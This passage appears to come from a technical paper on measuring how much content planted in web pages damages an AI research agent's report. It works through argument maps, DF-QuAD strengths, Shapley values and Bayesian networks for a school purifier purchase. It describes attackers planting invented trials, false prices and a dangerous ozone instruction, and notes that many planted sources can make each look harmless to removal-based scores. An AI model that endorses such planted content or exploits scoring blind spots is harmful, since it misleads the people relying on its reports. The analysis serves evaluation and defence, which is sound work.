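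Even P1 and P2 can look linked under the looser test, because a board that requires at least two sources would find either one insufficient alone. In *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, Yu and Zenker (2022) argue that this defeats the purpose of drawing an argument's structure before judging it, because analysts have to judge how strong the support is before they can draw the structure.

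False premises can make separate reasons appear linked. In Yu's example, someone argues that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. Readers would probably take these as two separate reasons. But both are false, so if we set one aside, the other gives no support, and the premises count as linked under one of Walton's tests. An invented trial would have the same effect on the purifier report. P1 would be false, so setting P2 aside would leave I without support, and P1 and P2 would appear linked. Evaluators should therefore draw the map as if every premise were true and only then mark the contaminated ones, so that the contamination doesn't change the map they use to measure it.

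For the district's question, treating I and A as linked is more useful because C recommends a purifier for every classroom, and a district without the money can't follow that advice. If the report had concluded only that purifiers are a good idea, affordability would be an extra point in favour. Whether to treat I and A as linked depends on what C recommends the district do, so evaluators should record the reason for their choice.

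Some programs, such as Stab and Gurevych's program for mapping student essays, leave the distinction between linked and convergent premises to a later stage of analysis. That is reasonable when the only goal is to find the arrows. But a severity score requires the distinction, because without it L1 and L2 would look like two independent reasons for A, and the case for affordability would seem to hold even if the price were false.

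A claim's role also doesn't determine how far to trust it. P1 and P2 have the same role, but a trial is usually better evidence than one district's experience. Vink and colleagues encountered this distinction when they showed GroundWork to four professionals. An attorney said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs those of lower courts, and an immunologist did not count papers without peer review as established evidence. They conclude that a system should keep a claim's role separate from its standing as evidence. Four guided demonstrations are weak evidence for a general rule, but the point is plausible. Any numerical strength for P1 and P2 has to come from something other than the shape of the map.

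### Premises that nobody states

The step from I and A to C relies on a rule the report never states, such as "the district should buy what reduces absence if it can afford to". On Hitchcock and Verheij's reading of Toulmin, such a rule is a licence to draw the conclusion, not a missing premise. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, instead use a language model to suggest plausible missing premises, which their program adds to the map as ordinary claims. They warn that some of these premises will be trivial. Their approach is more practical for scoring contamination, because evaluators can ask whether a planted page supplied the rule.

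In one of GroundWork's demonstrations, most of the evidence for a claim depends on an unstated rule. In the scenario, which Vink and colleagues wrote around real papers, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies of mice, so they support the claim only if results in mice carry over to people. No paper states that rule, and GroundWork labels it as inferred. The one large trial in patients gives good reason to doubt it, because tumours responded in 27.7% of patients given both treatments, compared with 36.0% of those given only the existing one. The researcher then limits her claim to mice.

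Contamination can also enter a report through a rule that the report never states. Suppose the seller's pages persuade the agent that fewer particles in the air always mean fewer sick days. The agent might then cite a real study of particle levels as evidence that purifiers reduce absence, without writing down the rule. A checker who looked up each sentence of evidence would find that it was true.

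F raises a related difficulty because the report doesn't make clear how it connects to the recommendation. A board member could reasonably ask why the district should buy purifiers instead of hiring another school nurse. The answer may be that classroom air is the main front in child health, in which case F is a premise whose link to C the report doesn't state. Or F may only set the tone, and the report may never have compared purifiers with anything else.

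The text does not show which reading is right. Reading F as a premise is more charitable to the report, since none of the other nine claims makes the comparison. But that reading makes the contamination more serious, because a slanted sentence becomes part of the case for buying. An evaluator could score the report both ways and give the range. PRISM, by contrast, gives F its highest weight on either reading.

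### Attacks on claims and on steps

So far all the arrows have shown support, but claims can also count against a conclusion. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways to defeat a piece of reasoning. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't establish the conclusion, which may still be true.

Pollock's example begins with someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from what Herbert said to what is true, but it does not show that Herbert is wrong about swans or that he never made the statement.

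An attack on a premise challenges a fact that the reasoning starts from. The table gives an example of each kind of attack on the case for I.

| New claim | What it attacks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The trial never took place. | P1 | I loses P1 but keeps P2. |
| The trial schools also started a hand-washing campaign. | The step from P1 to I | P1 is still true but gives much less reason to believe I. P2 is unaffected. |
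| A larger trial found no change in absence. | I | I is in doubt, whether the support comes from P1 or P2. |

If the claim about hand-washing is false, it wrongly removes one line of support for claim I. A false report of a larger trial does more damage, because it counts against I no matter how many premises support I.

Evaluators should record which part of an argument each attack targets, because writers use terms such as "rebuttal" differently. Pollock reserves "rebutting" for attacks on a conclusion. Pirozelli and colleagues give "The lawn isn't wet at all" as an example of a rebuttal, but it denies a premise in an argument that it rained. Toulmin described rebuttals in several ways, and Hitchcock and Verheij report that in a formal version of his scheme, a rebuttal has five possible targets, including the data, the warrant and the claim.

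### Hard cases

A false objection may do no damage if the report answers it. Suppose a rival plants a post claiming that purifiers are too noisy for lessons, and the report cites measurements showing that they are quiet. In Pollock's account, an argument regains its force when the objection to it is defeated, as Simon's remark does for the claim that all swans are white. The false objection is connected to the recommendation, but the recommendation stands. A score that penalised every contaminated claim with a path to C would be too harsh here, so the score should also depend on whether the reply defeats the objection.

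An unanswered false objection can overturn a sound conclusion. Suppose the rival instead invents a large trial that found no benefit, and the agent has no reason to trust the real trial more. Pollock argues that if two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, and we have nothing else to go on, we should believe neither. The agent might therefore drop its recommendation, although every claim in favour of buying is true. If a purifier is worth $700 a year and really costs $300, a district that buys none gives up a net benefit of $160,000. On a map with only supporting arrows, the invented trial would be an aside, so "no chain of reasons" in the definition of an aside has to cover reasons against a conclusion as well as reasons for it.

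Sometimes a summary does damage by leaving words out. Suppose a genuine study found that purifiers reduce absence in schools near busy roads, and a planted summary omits the last five words. The report then states I without a limit. If the district's schools are in the countryside, the study no longer supports the recommendation. A program that splits text into claims has nothing to extract here, because "in schools near busy roads" can't be checked on its own. GroundWork gives each qualifier its own node, which helps someone working from the original study. Someone who had only the planted summary would leave that node out of the map. The simplest treatment is to count the broader version of I as a different claim and mark that claim as contaminated.

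One claim can also support two conclusions. Suppose the purifier report adds that the $30,000 left over will pay for cleaning the air ducts. The price now supports both the purchase and the duct cleaning. If the real price is $340, the purifiers cost $136,000 and still fit the budget, but only $14,000 is left for the ducts. The error overturns only the conclusion about the ducts, so L1 needs a separate role for each conclusion.

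Many mapping schemes cannot record a divergent argument, in which one premise supports several claims, because they represent arguments as trees where each premise supports only one claim. Stab and Gurevych consider a tree reasonable for student essays, and cite a study in which 5.26% of arguments in political speeches were divergent. The share may be higher in research reports, which often use the same prices and trial results to answer several subquestions.

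A claim that supports two competing conclusions may not help anyone choose between them. Vink and colleagues give the example of a city that could build protected bike lanes everywhere or only on busy roads. Evidence that the lanes reduce injuries supports both plans, while an objection about access for emergency vehicles helps the city choose between them. Likewise, the claim that purifiers work supports buying either 400 or 250. The choice depends on the price, so a false price can change how many are bought even if everyone agrees that purifiers work.

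### Reports that inform without arguing

Suppose the district had asked only how schools clean their air. The agent might return a survey of purifiers, ventilation systems and open windows, with the cost of each and no recommendation. No claim in the survey supports a conclusion, so every claim is an aside. A harm score based on roles would be zero even if every price were false. People often use research agents to learn about a subject, so a critic could fairly object that argument maps don't suit the resulting reports.

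A defender can reply that readers bring their own questions. If the board reads the survey to decide what to buy, that decision is the conclusion the text lacks. The price of a purifier then becomes a premise in the board's reasoning, although it supports nothing in the text. Toulmin wrote about people defending claims they already hold, but Hitchcock has extended his model to inquiries that start with a question and no answer. GroundWork also relies on its user, taking an analytic goal as well as the documents, and the user can then write the claim to test. Different users can build different arguments from the same documents.

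The reply is convincing when the reader's decision is known, but it means that a severity score depends on the question as well as the report. A false price for a ventilation system could mislead the board but make no difference to a student writing about the history of school buildings. Evaluators can use the user's decision if the user asked the agent for help with one. If the user asked something broader, evaluators have to guess the decision and the steps that lead to it, and their guesses may differ.

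Evaluators could choose a decision that makes the contamination look mild or severe. They can limit this freedom by writing down a few likely decisions before they learn which claims are contaminated, then scoring the report for each. For some texts, such as biographies, there may be no plausible decision, and counting every claim equally is still a sensible choice.

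## Calculating how much a conclusion depends on a claim

The map of the purifier report shows that both the trial (P1) and the price (L1) support the recommendation (C), but not which of them C depends on more. To find out, evaluators can give each claim a number for its strength, calculate the conclusion's strength, and see how that result changes when a premise changes. A claim's contribution is the share of the conclusion's calculated strength due to that claim.

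The arithmetic is simple, but evaluators have to choose the starting numbers, how premises combine and what counts as a change. P1 contributes four times as much to C as L1 does under one set of choices, and half as much under another.

### Passing strength up the map

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted graph in which arrows show which claims support or attack others. Each claim has a starting strength between 0 and 1, which represents how credible or important it is before we consider the claims that support or attack it. A rule then works upward from the premises to calculate every claim's final strength. The analysis covers only graphs without loops, because strengths in a loop may never settle. An evaluator would therefore have to break any loops in a report's reasoning first.

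A popular rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the full definition. The rule first combines the final strengths of a claim's supporters, s₁, s₂ and so on:

combined support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

It combines the attackers in the same way, then compares the two totals. If they are equal, the claim keeps its starting strength. Otherwise:

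- if support is greater, final strength = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack);
- if attack is greater, final strength = start − start × (attack − support).

Net support therefore moves a claim's strength some fraction of the way from its starting value to 1, and net attack moves it some fraction of the way to 0. Researchers now use the rule with language models. For example, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) has a model argue for or against a possible outcome of a debate from each speaker's point of view, then uses DF-QuAD or a variant with weighted arrows to calculate the outcome's strength from those arguments.

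For the purifier report, suppose for illustration that P1 and L1 start at 0.8, P2 and L2 at 0.6, and the three claims that rest on others (I, A and C) at a neutral 0.5. P1 and P2 support the claim that purifiers reduce absence (I), so their combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.92. That moves I 92% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to a final strength of 0.96. If the report also cited a larger trial, with a strength of 0.7, that found no benefit, the net support would be 0.92 − 0.7, or 0.22, and the final strength of I would be 0.61.

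### Four measures of contribution

Kampik and colleagues compare four ways to measure what one claim contributes to another. The table applies them to P1 and P2 as premises for I.

| Measure | What it calculates | P1 | P2 | Property that only this measure guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall in the conclusion's strength when we delete the claim | 0.16 | 0.06 | Matches the effect of deleting the claim |
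| Intrinsic removal | The same, after we cut the arrows leading into the claim | 0.16 | 0.06 | None |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding the claim, over every order of adding the claims | 0.28 | 0.18 | Contributions add up to the conclusion's total change |
| Gradient | Change in the conclusion per unit of change in the claim's starting strength, for very small changes | 0.20 | 0.10 | Matches the effect of small changes |

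Deleting P1 lowers I from 0.96 to 0.80, and deleting only P2 lowers it to 0.90. Deleting both lowers it back to 0.50, a loss of 0.46, which is more than twice the sum of the two separate losses. Each premise partly compensates for the loss of the other, so deleting one at a time understates their combined effect.

The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects for this. Adding P1 first raises I from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Adding it after P2 raises I by only 0.16. P1's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.18 for P2, and the two values add up to 0.46.

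Intrinsic removal and plain removal give different results only when other claims support or attack the contributor. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, an objection has a starting strength of 0.5, and a supporter raises it to 0.75. Plain removal deletes the objection, which raises the conclusion's strength by 0.375. Intrinsic removal cuts the link from the supporter first, so deleting the objection then raises the conclusion's strength by 0.25, the part due to the objection's own starting strength.

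Under all four measures, a claim with no path to the conclusion contributes nothing. The founding year (D) and the ozone instruction (S) are asides, so they correctly score zero. But under DF-QuAD, only the Shapley value guarantees that some claim gets credit whenever the conclusion's strength has changed. Suppose two attackers each have a strength of 1, so that either is enough to push the conclusion to 0. Deleting just one leaves the conclusion at 0, so the removal measure gives neither attacker credit, even though the conclusion has lost all its strength. No measure guarantees that a claim closer to the conclusion contributes at least as much as one further away, so distance on the map is a poor guide to how much a claim contributes.

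The choice of measure can change a ranking even in a small graph. Kampik and colleagues apply all four measures to a film's rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, where acting and directing count for the film and the script counts against it. One of the actors contributes more than the directing when measured by removal (0.011 against 0.008), but the directing contributes more when measured by Shapley value (0.011 against 0.006).

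Removal is the natural way to measure what one contaminated claim did to a report, while the Shapley value is better for dividing the damage among several. The gradient suits contamination least because it measures the effect of a small change in trust, and finding out that a trial is invented changes our trust in it a lot.

### Why removal and gradient can have opposite signs

A claim can both help and harm a conclusion. Suppose the purifier report says that the machines must run at full speed all day. This supports a reason to buy them (the air will be cleaner) and two objections (they will be noisy and use a lot of electricity). The reason and both objections start at 0 and get all their strength from this claim. Kampik and colleagues use a graph with this shape.

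If the claim has strength e, the recommendation's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × e × (1 − e). This falls from 0.5 to 0.375 as e rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0.5 as e rises to 1. The combined strength of the two objections grows faster at first, but it can't exceed 1, so the strength of the single reason eventually matches it.

At e = 0.6, the recommendation has a strength of 0.38. Deleting the claim would raise it to 0.5, so the removal measure gives −0.12. But making the claim slightly stronger would also raise the recommendation, and the gradient is +0.10. The signs differ because removal compares the recommendation's strength with and without the claim, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change in the claim's strength. At e = 0.5 the gradient is zero, although deleting the claim would still change the recommendation by 0.125. Kampik and colleagues find the same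 disagreement under a different strength rule, the quadratic energy model, where removal gives −0.011 and the gradient is +0.030.

This conflict can't arise among the ten claims in the original report, because none of them attacks another. It can arise in reports that weigh costs against benefits, where one fact often counts on both sides. An evaluator who used the gradient there might conclude that a false claim had helped the recommendation when the claim had hurt it.

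### From the premises to the recommendation

DF-QuAD treats all supporters as convergent, but the price (L1) and the budget (L2) are linked, because affordability (A) needs both. A simple fix is to multiply the strengths of linked premises and treat the product as a single supporter. This is a modelling choice for the example and not part of DF-QuAD.

Published work describes more general methods. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) extend strength rules of this family to graphs in which a set of claims can act together. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024) calculates strengths for arguments with several premises. *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020) presents an earlier framework that includes joint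 support but does not assign strengths.

The product of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.48, which raises A from 0.5 to 0.74. Deleting either premise removes all of this support and lowers A by 0.24. Adding up the separate deletions overstates the damage here, because they total 0.48 while deleting both premises together lowers A by only 0.24. The Shapley value assigns each premise 0.12.

In the last step, we infer C from I and A. The table shows how much strength C loses when we delete various premises, first treating I and A as independent reasons and then as linked ones.

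| Premises deleted | Loss if I and A are independent | Loss if I and A are linked |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (trial) | 0.021 | 0.059 |
| P2 (neighbouring district) | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| L1 (price) | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| L2 (classrooms and budget) | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

With every claim in place, C has a strength of 0.995 if I and A are independent and 0.855 if they are linked. In the independent version, I is strong enough to support C almost fully without A, so weakening A has little effect on C. In the linked version, C needs both claims, and A is the weaker of the two.

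The ranking of the trial and the price therefore reverses, even though the claims and their starting strengths are the same. It also reverses if I and A start at 0 instead of 0.5. P1 then contributes 0.083 and L1 contributes 0.019 in the independent version, while in the linked version they contribute 0.077 and 0.221 respectively. The linked version suits this report better, but that is a judgement about one step in the argument, and other evaluators may disagree.

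The result also depends on how the evaluator combines linked premises. If the evaluator uses the strength of the weakest one instead of multiplying, A would finish at 0.8. Deleting P1 would lower I only to 0.8, which would leave the minimum unchanged. P1 would therefore contribute nothing to C, while L1 would contribute 0.15.

Calculating Shapley values requires deciding which claims share the credit. If we divide credit for the linked version among all six claims below C, as Kampik and colleagues do, P1 gets 0.023 and L1 gets 0.027, while I and A get 0.133 each. If we divide it only among the four basic premises and keep I and A in place throughout, P1 gets 0.079 and L1 gets 0.051. The choice therefore changes which of P1 and L1 ranks higher, even though the map and the strengths are the same. Readers can't see that choice if an evaluator publishes only the resulting weights.

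### Contaminated claims that work together

Someone who plants false pages can easily plant several. Suppose the seller invented both the trial and the fall in absences next door. With I and A linked, deleting both P1 and P2 lowers C by 0.170, while deleting P1 alone lowers it by 0.059 and deleting P2 alone by 0.022, a sum of about 0.08. A score that adds up single deletions would therefore miss about half the damage, and it would miss more as the attacker added more sources.

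This happens because strengths saturate. If five independent premises, each with strength 0.8, support I, deleting any one of them lowers I by less than 0.001, while the Shapley value gives each about 0.10. An attacker could therefore make every planted source look harmless by planting enough of them. Changing the strength rule helps only a little. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that the quadratic energy model satisfies strict monotonicity, the requirement that stronger support always produces a stronger conclusion, while DF-QuAD does not. Yet when Kampik and colleagues gave a conclusion ten full-strength supporters under the quadratic energy model, removing any one of them changed the conclusion too little to see on their chart, even though each had a Shapley value of about 0.05.

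*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) extends the four measures to sets of claims. The simplest extension deletes the whole set at once, which gives the 0.170 above. Another groups claims, for example by who put them forward, and calculates a Shapley value for each group. An evaluator could put all the claims from the seller's pages in one group and all those from the district's own accounts in another. As long as the grouping stays fixed, the groups' values add up to the conclusion's total change.

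Grouping also makes the calculation practical. Calculating an exact Shapley value for one premise in a report with 29 requires evaluating about 268 million combinations of the other premises. Grouping the premises into five sources reduces this to 16 combinations of the other sources for each source's value.

Two claims can also weaken a conclusion separately but strengthen it together, as in an example from Naudot and colleagues. Something similar could happen with planted evidence. Suppose the report cites two trials, each with a strength of 0.8, whose results match to the last digit. Each trial supports I, but the match suggests that one was copied, an objection that depends on both trials. If the objection starts at 0 and gets its strength from the product of the trials' strengths, I finishes at 0.66. Deleting either trial removes the objection and raises I to 0.90. Deleting both leaves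 I at 0.50. An evaluator who tested the trials one at a time would conclude that both had hurt the case for purifiers, even though together they are its only support.

### Deleting a claim and learning that it is false

Every removal measure compares the report with one that lacks the contaminated claim. But a district that discovers the price is wrong learns the real price rather than going without one, and the conclusion that follows depends on that price.

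If the real price is $340, the corrected claim still supports affordability, and C does not change. If the real price is $500, the price and budget together show that the purchase is unaffordable. If the corrected price has the same strength as the false one, the price and budget attack A with a strength of 0.48, which lowers A to 0.26. In the linked version, this lowers C by 0.230, whereas deleting the price lowers C by 0.115 whichever price is real. Deletion therefore overstates the effect of the smaller error and understates the effect of the larger one.

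When evidence is invented, deleting the claim is more accurate. If the trial never took place, there is no true result to replace the false one, and only P2 is left to support I. If both claims came from the same source, the discovery may also affect how much the district should trust P2.

A Bayesian network can represent that connection. Each claim in the network is either true or false, and a table gives the probability that it is true for each combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. For the purifier report, a simple network reproduces the figures above exactly. In this network, P1 and P2 are true with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, independently of each other. I is certain if either is true and has a probability of 0.5 if both are false. The probability that I is false is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the probability that it is true is 0.96.

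The agreement no longer holds when the premises share a source. Suppose the seller is honest with probability 0.6, in which case both claims are true. If the seller is dishonest, P2 is false and P1 is true half the time. P1 and P2 still have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, but the probability of I is now 0.90 because the two claims are no longer independent evidence. If the district ignores P1, the probability of I falls to 0.80. If the district learns that P1 is false, it also learns that the seller is dishonest and P2 is false, so the probability of I falls to 0.50, a drop four times as large as the one from ignoring P1.

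Bayesian networks can also be extended to calculate decision harm directly. Adding choices and their values to a network makes it an influence diagram, which can calculate the expected value of buying 400 purifiers or 250. DF-QuAD gives C a strength of 0.855, but that isn't the probability that buying is right, and it isn't measured in dollars or sick days.

The drawback is that a claim with five premises needs 32 probabilities unless the evaluator assumes a simple pattern like the one above, and a report on a new subject doesn't provide any of them. DF-QuAD needs only one starting strength per claim, so it is easier to apply to most reports. But an evaluator who knows that several claims share a planted source should model that source explicitly, even if the probabilities are rough.

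### The weakest-premise rule

A much simpler method gives an argument the score of its weakest premise. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan et al., 2026) uses it to find factual errors in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A language model that isn't given the paper rewrites each comment as one to six premises. A cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of text then estimates whether each premise is true, using the paper or, if the paper doesn't have enough information, general knowledge. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score, because a comment that relies on a false premise contains an error.

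The method did about as well as GPT-5.5 given the whole paper, at roughly half the cost. On reviews of language-processing papers, it scored a comment with an error lower than a correct one 63.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for chance. On machine-learning reviews, the lowest premise score separated errors from correct comments slightly better than the average score did (61.8% against 59.4%), but the average did slightly better (54.7% against 53.3%) when the task also included errors of judgement, such as raising an unimportant concern.

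The rule in effect treats all premises as linked, which suits L1 and L2 but not P1 and P2. If the trial turned out to be invented, the purifier report would score close to zero, even though P2 still supports I. A wrong founding year would have the same effect if the model listed it as a premise. Song and colleagues traced 3 of 85 sampled false alarms to a side premise that set the minimum. Long reports have many more side premises than short comments.

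The rule also becomes less reliable as the number of premises grows. When the researchers replaced their checking model with one that more often rejected correct premises, the 63.0% fell to 54.0%, because one false alarm is enough to flag a comment and comments had 3.3 premises on average. With 30 premises and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 79% of flawless reports would have at least one false alarm. The rule is a sensible way to decide which comments a person should check, but using it as a severity score for research reports would again count any error as a failure.

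### A score for the whole report

The measures above can be combined into a score for a whole report. An evaluator would work through five steps:

1. Draw the map and set the starting strengths before learning which claims are contaminated.
2. Mark the claims that carry planted content and that the report endorses.
3. Correct the marked claims. Delete invented evidence, replace wrong figures with the real ones, redo any sums that use them, and restore findings that clean runs show the planted pages displaced.
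4. Recalculate the conclusion and take the difference.
5. Divide the difference among the planted sources by Shapley value, and list dangerous instructions separately.

In symbols, with σ for final strength:

damage = | σ(C in the report as written) − σ(C after correction) |

The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference, so a planted objection that wrongly weakens a recommendation also counts as damage. If a report has several conclusions, the evaluator can weight each by its importance to the user's question and add up the results.

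The table compares this score with the contamination rate and with PRISM, which weights claims by type. The table treats I and A as linked and F as an aside.

| Contaminated claims | Contamination rate | PRISM | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, real price $500 | 10% | 7.8% | 0.230 |
| L1, real price $340 | 10% | 7.8% | 0 |
| P1, invented trial | 10% | 7.8% | 0.059 |
| D, wrong founding year | 10% | 7.8% | 0 |
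| F, slanted claim about child health | 10% | 15.7% | 0 |
| S, ozone during lessons | 10% | 9.8% | 0, with a safety warning |
| P1 and P2, both invented | 20% | 15.7% | 0.170 |
| P1 invented and L1 really $500 | 20% | 15.7% | 0.251 |

In the last row, the Shapley value assigns 0.211 of the damage to the price and 0.040 to the trial. A developer could therefore see that a defence achieved little if it caught the corrupted trial claim but missed the corrupted price.

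The order of these results is easier to defend than the exact numbers. With a real price of $500, the district can't follow the recommendation, yet C still has a strength of 0.625 after correction. If the evaluator is certain that the purchase is unaffordable and sets A to 0, C falls only to its starting strength of 0.5, because losing support can't lower a claim further, and the damage rises from 0.230 to 0.355. If the evaluator also adds a claim, held with certainty, that the purchase exceeds the budget, and has it attack C, then C falls to 0 and the damage is 0.855. All three versions are reasonable descriptions of the same mistake. A damage score of 0.3 therefore means little by itself, and the scores of two reports are comparable only if evaluators applied the same conventions to both.

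The score combines published parts with the modelling choices described above, and there appears to be no published test of a score like it. Some recent work covers parts of the problem. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a language model to extract a graph of claims from a research report and mark each supporting relation as "necessary" or "contributory", which is close to the distinction between linked and convergent premises. It instructs the model to extract the argument the report makes, whether or not the claims are true, so a graph like this could supply the first step. But it puts factors considered together in a recommendation into a separate category, "synthesis", which gets neither label. The step from I and A to C might well belong in that category, and that step determines whether the price or the trial matters more.

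*DRBench Pro* (2026) passes scores up a tree of knowledge, as DF-QuAD passes strengths up a map, but it measures how much of a subject a report covers. The closest thing to a test of the damage score is an experiment in *DREAM* (2026), which compared sound reports on 10 complex questions with fluent versions containing deliberate flaws such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. DREAM's measure of reasoning quality fell by about 40% on the flawed versions, while an existing measure fell by about 9% and often rated them higher than the sound ones. This shows that a score can respond to broken reasoning in fluent prose. A test of the damage score would also have to vary which premise was false while keeping the number of false claims the same, which this experiment did not do.

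## How reliably an argument map can be drawn from a report

Calculating the damage score requires an argument map. The purifier report is short enough to map by hand, but a real report may contain hundreds of claims, so evaluators would probably have a language model draw the map. Models do this fairly well for arguments of a few sentences, but there appears to be no published test of how accurately they map a full research report. A single wrong arrow can make a severity score several times too low.

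### From text to map

Language models often lose track of the overall structure when they try to map a text in one go, according to Pirozelli and colleagues, so their system works in steps, some of them optional. On the purifier report, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Find the claims. The model lists the statements that contribute to the argument and leaves out the rest. It can also merge repeated claims and reword unclear ones.
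2. Find the main conclusion, here the recommendation to buy (C).
3. Work back to the premises. The model asks which claims support or attack C, and finds that purifiers reduce absence (I) and that the purchase is affordable (A). It then asks the same question about I and A, and so on down.
4. Find a place for any claim that is still unconnected.
5. Sort the premises of each conclusion into linked and convergent.
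6. Add premises that the text leaves unstated, such as the rule that leads from I and A to C.
7. Separate attacks on a claim from attacks on a step of reasoning.

Step 4 is risky for a severity score. The model should drop the maker's founding date (D) in step 1, but if it doesn't, step 4 pushes it to attach D somewhere, even though D plays no part in the argument. Pirozelli and colleagues include step 4 because maps tend to lose claims without it. That makes sense for textbook arguments, where most sentences contribute to the argument, but research reports contain many asides.

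### Accuracy on short texts

Pirozelli and colleagues first tested the system on 42 arguments from a textbook, which averaged 332 characters, or a few sentences. The system found the right conclusion in 92.5% of cases. Most of its mistakes came from merging the conclusion with a premise or from texts that left the conclusion unstated. It got 80.6% of the relations between claims right, but this figure excludes arguments where the system's map and the textbook's diagram shared fewer than two claims. Two people rated how well it distinguished linked from convergent premises, and gave it an average of 2.85 out of 3.

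An accuracy of 80.6% per arrow can mean much lower accuracy for a chain of arrows or a whole map. Two arrows connect the price (L1) to the recommendation (C), one from L1 to A and one from A to C. If the system gets each arrow right 80.6% of the time, independently, it gets both right 65% of the time and all six arrows in the purifier map right only 27% of the time.

The second test used two public collections of texts that people had already annotated. Researchers score such tests with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's arrows that are right) and recall (the share of the right arrows that the model found):

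F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model draws eight arrows for the purifier report and five of them are among the correct six, its precision is 62.5%, its recall is 83.3% and its F1 is 71.4%.

| F1 score | Medical abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claims | 59.7% | 33.0% |
| Finding the arrows, using its own claims | 20.8% | 0.4% |
| Finding the arrows, using the annotators' claims | 51.5% | 22.9% |
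| Earlier trained system finding the arrows, using its own claims | 39.7% | 55.7% |

The very low scores in the second row exaggerate the failure, because a claim counts as found only if the model marks exactly the same words as the annotators. If the annotators marked "each unit costs $300 a year" and the model marked "costs $300 a year", the model is scored as missing one claim and inventing another, and any arrow from that claim is counted as wrong too. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted claims that were at least 60% similar to the annotators' claims, F1 for finding claims in the essays was about 82%.

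Exact matching probably explains most of the drop on medical abstracts. If about 60% of claims match, only about 36% of arrows have a match at both ends. The system scored 51.5% with the annotators' claims, and 36% of that is 18%, close to the actual 20.8%. The same calculation for essays gives 2.5%, well above the actual 0.4%.

The system also draws arrows between claims poorly. On essays, it scored only 22.9% even when given the annotators' claims, while an earlier system trained on annotated texts scored 55.7% without them. Some of the gap probably comes from the annotators' conventions, which a trained system can learn. Pirozelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better.

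Other work suggests that arrows are harder to find than claims. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested mid-sized open models and trained systems on short conversations. They scored the results under an exact rule and a looser one that accepted claims with half their text in common. They concluded that the main difficulty was identifying the arrows between claims, largely because speakers often leave these connections unstated.

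Arrows are harder to find between claims that are far apart in the text. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (2025) reports an F1 of nearly 70% for arrows between neighbouring claims in student essays, but only a little over 50% when seven other claims come between them. In a second collection, with more tangled arguments, F1 fell to zero when three claims came between them. Larger models seem to help. In *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026), switching to a larger version of the same model raised F1 from 45.3% to 57.1% for arrows to an essay's main claim, which often cross paragraphs.

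### How far people agree

A model can't be expected to match annotators better than they match one another. For the student essays, three people independently drew arrows between the same claims in 80 essays. Their agreement on support, corrected for chance, was 0.71 out of a possible 1. When one person drew a support arrow between two claims, another drew the same arrow about 61% of the time and left the pair unconnected the other 39%. The researchers put human F1 for finding arrows at 75.5%, which is a practical ceiling for this kind of text.

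Annotators would probably agree less on research reports than on essays. The essay annotators judged only pairs of claims within one paragraph, and they agreed less when a paragraph had several claims or a chain of reasoning. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), annotators agreed on 76.6% of decisions about whether one sentence supported, attacked or had no bearing on another. *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021) describes a collection of 40 full scientific papers with 5,790 support relations, and reports low agreement between its annotators. In more than 1,000 cases, a single claim or piece of data was split between separate places in the paper. People's close agreement with PRISM's labels suggests that labelling a claim's type is easier.

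Two people can also draw different maps that are both reasonable. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared the reasons experts and three language models gave for rejecting 84 false claims that misrepresent real scientific studies. GPT-5 turned each explanation into a graph that ran from the misrepresented study's findings, through premises, to one or more named fallacies. The researchers split the graphs into chains, one for each fallacy. A model's chain matched an expert's if it named the same fallacy and the other parts had roughly the same meaning.

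Few chains matched an expert's: 19.0% for GPT-5, 11.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10.2% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers then checked whether the study supported each remaining chain and whether the chain justified rejecting the claim. In total, they accepted 80% to 87% of chains as valid.

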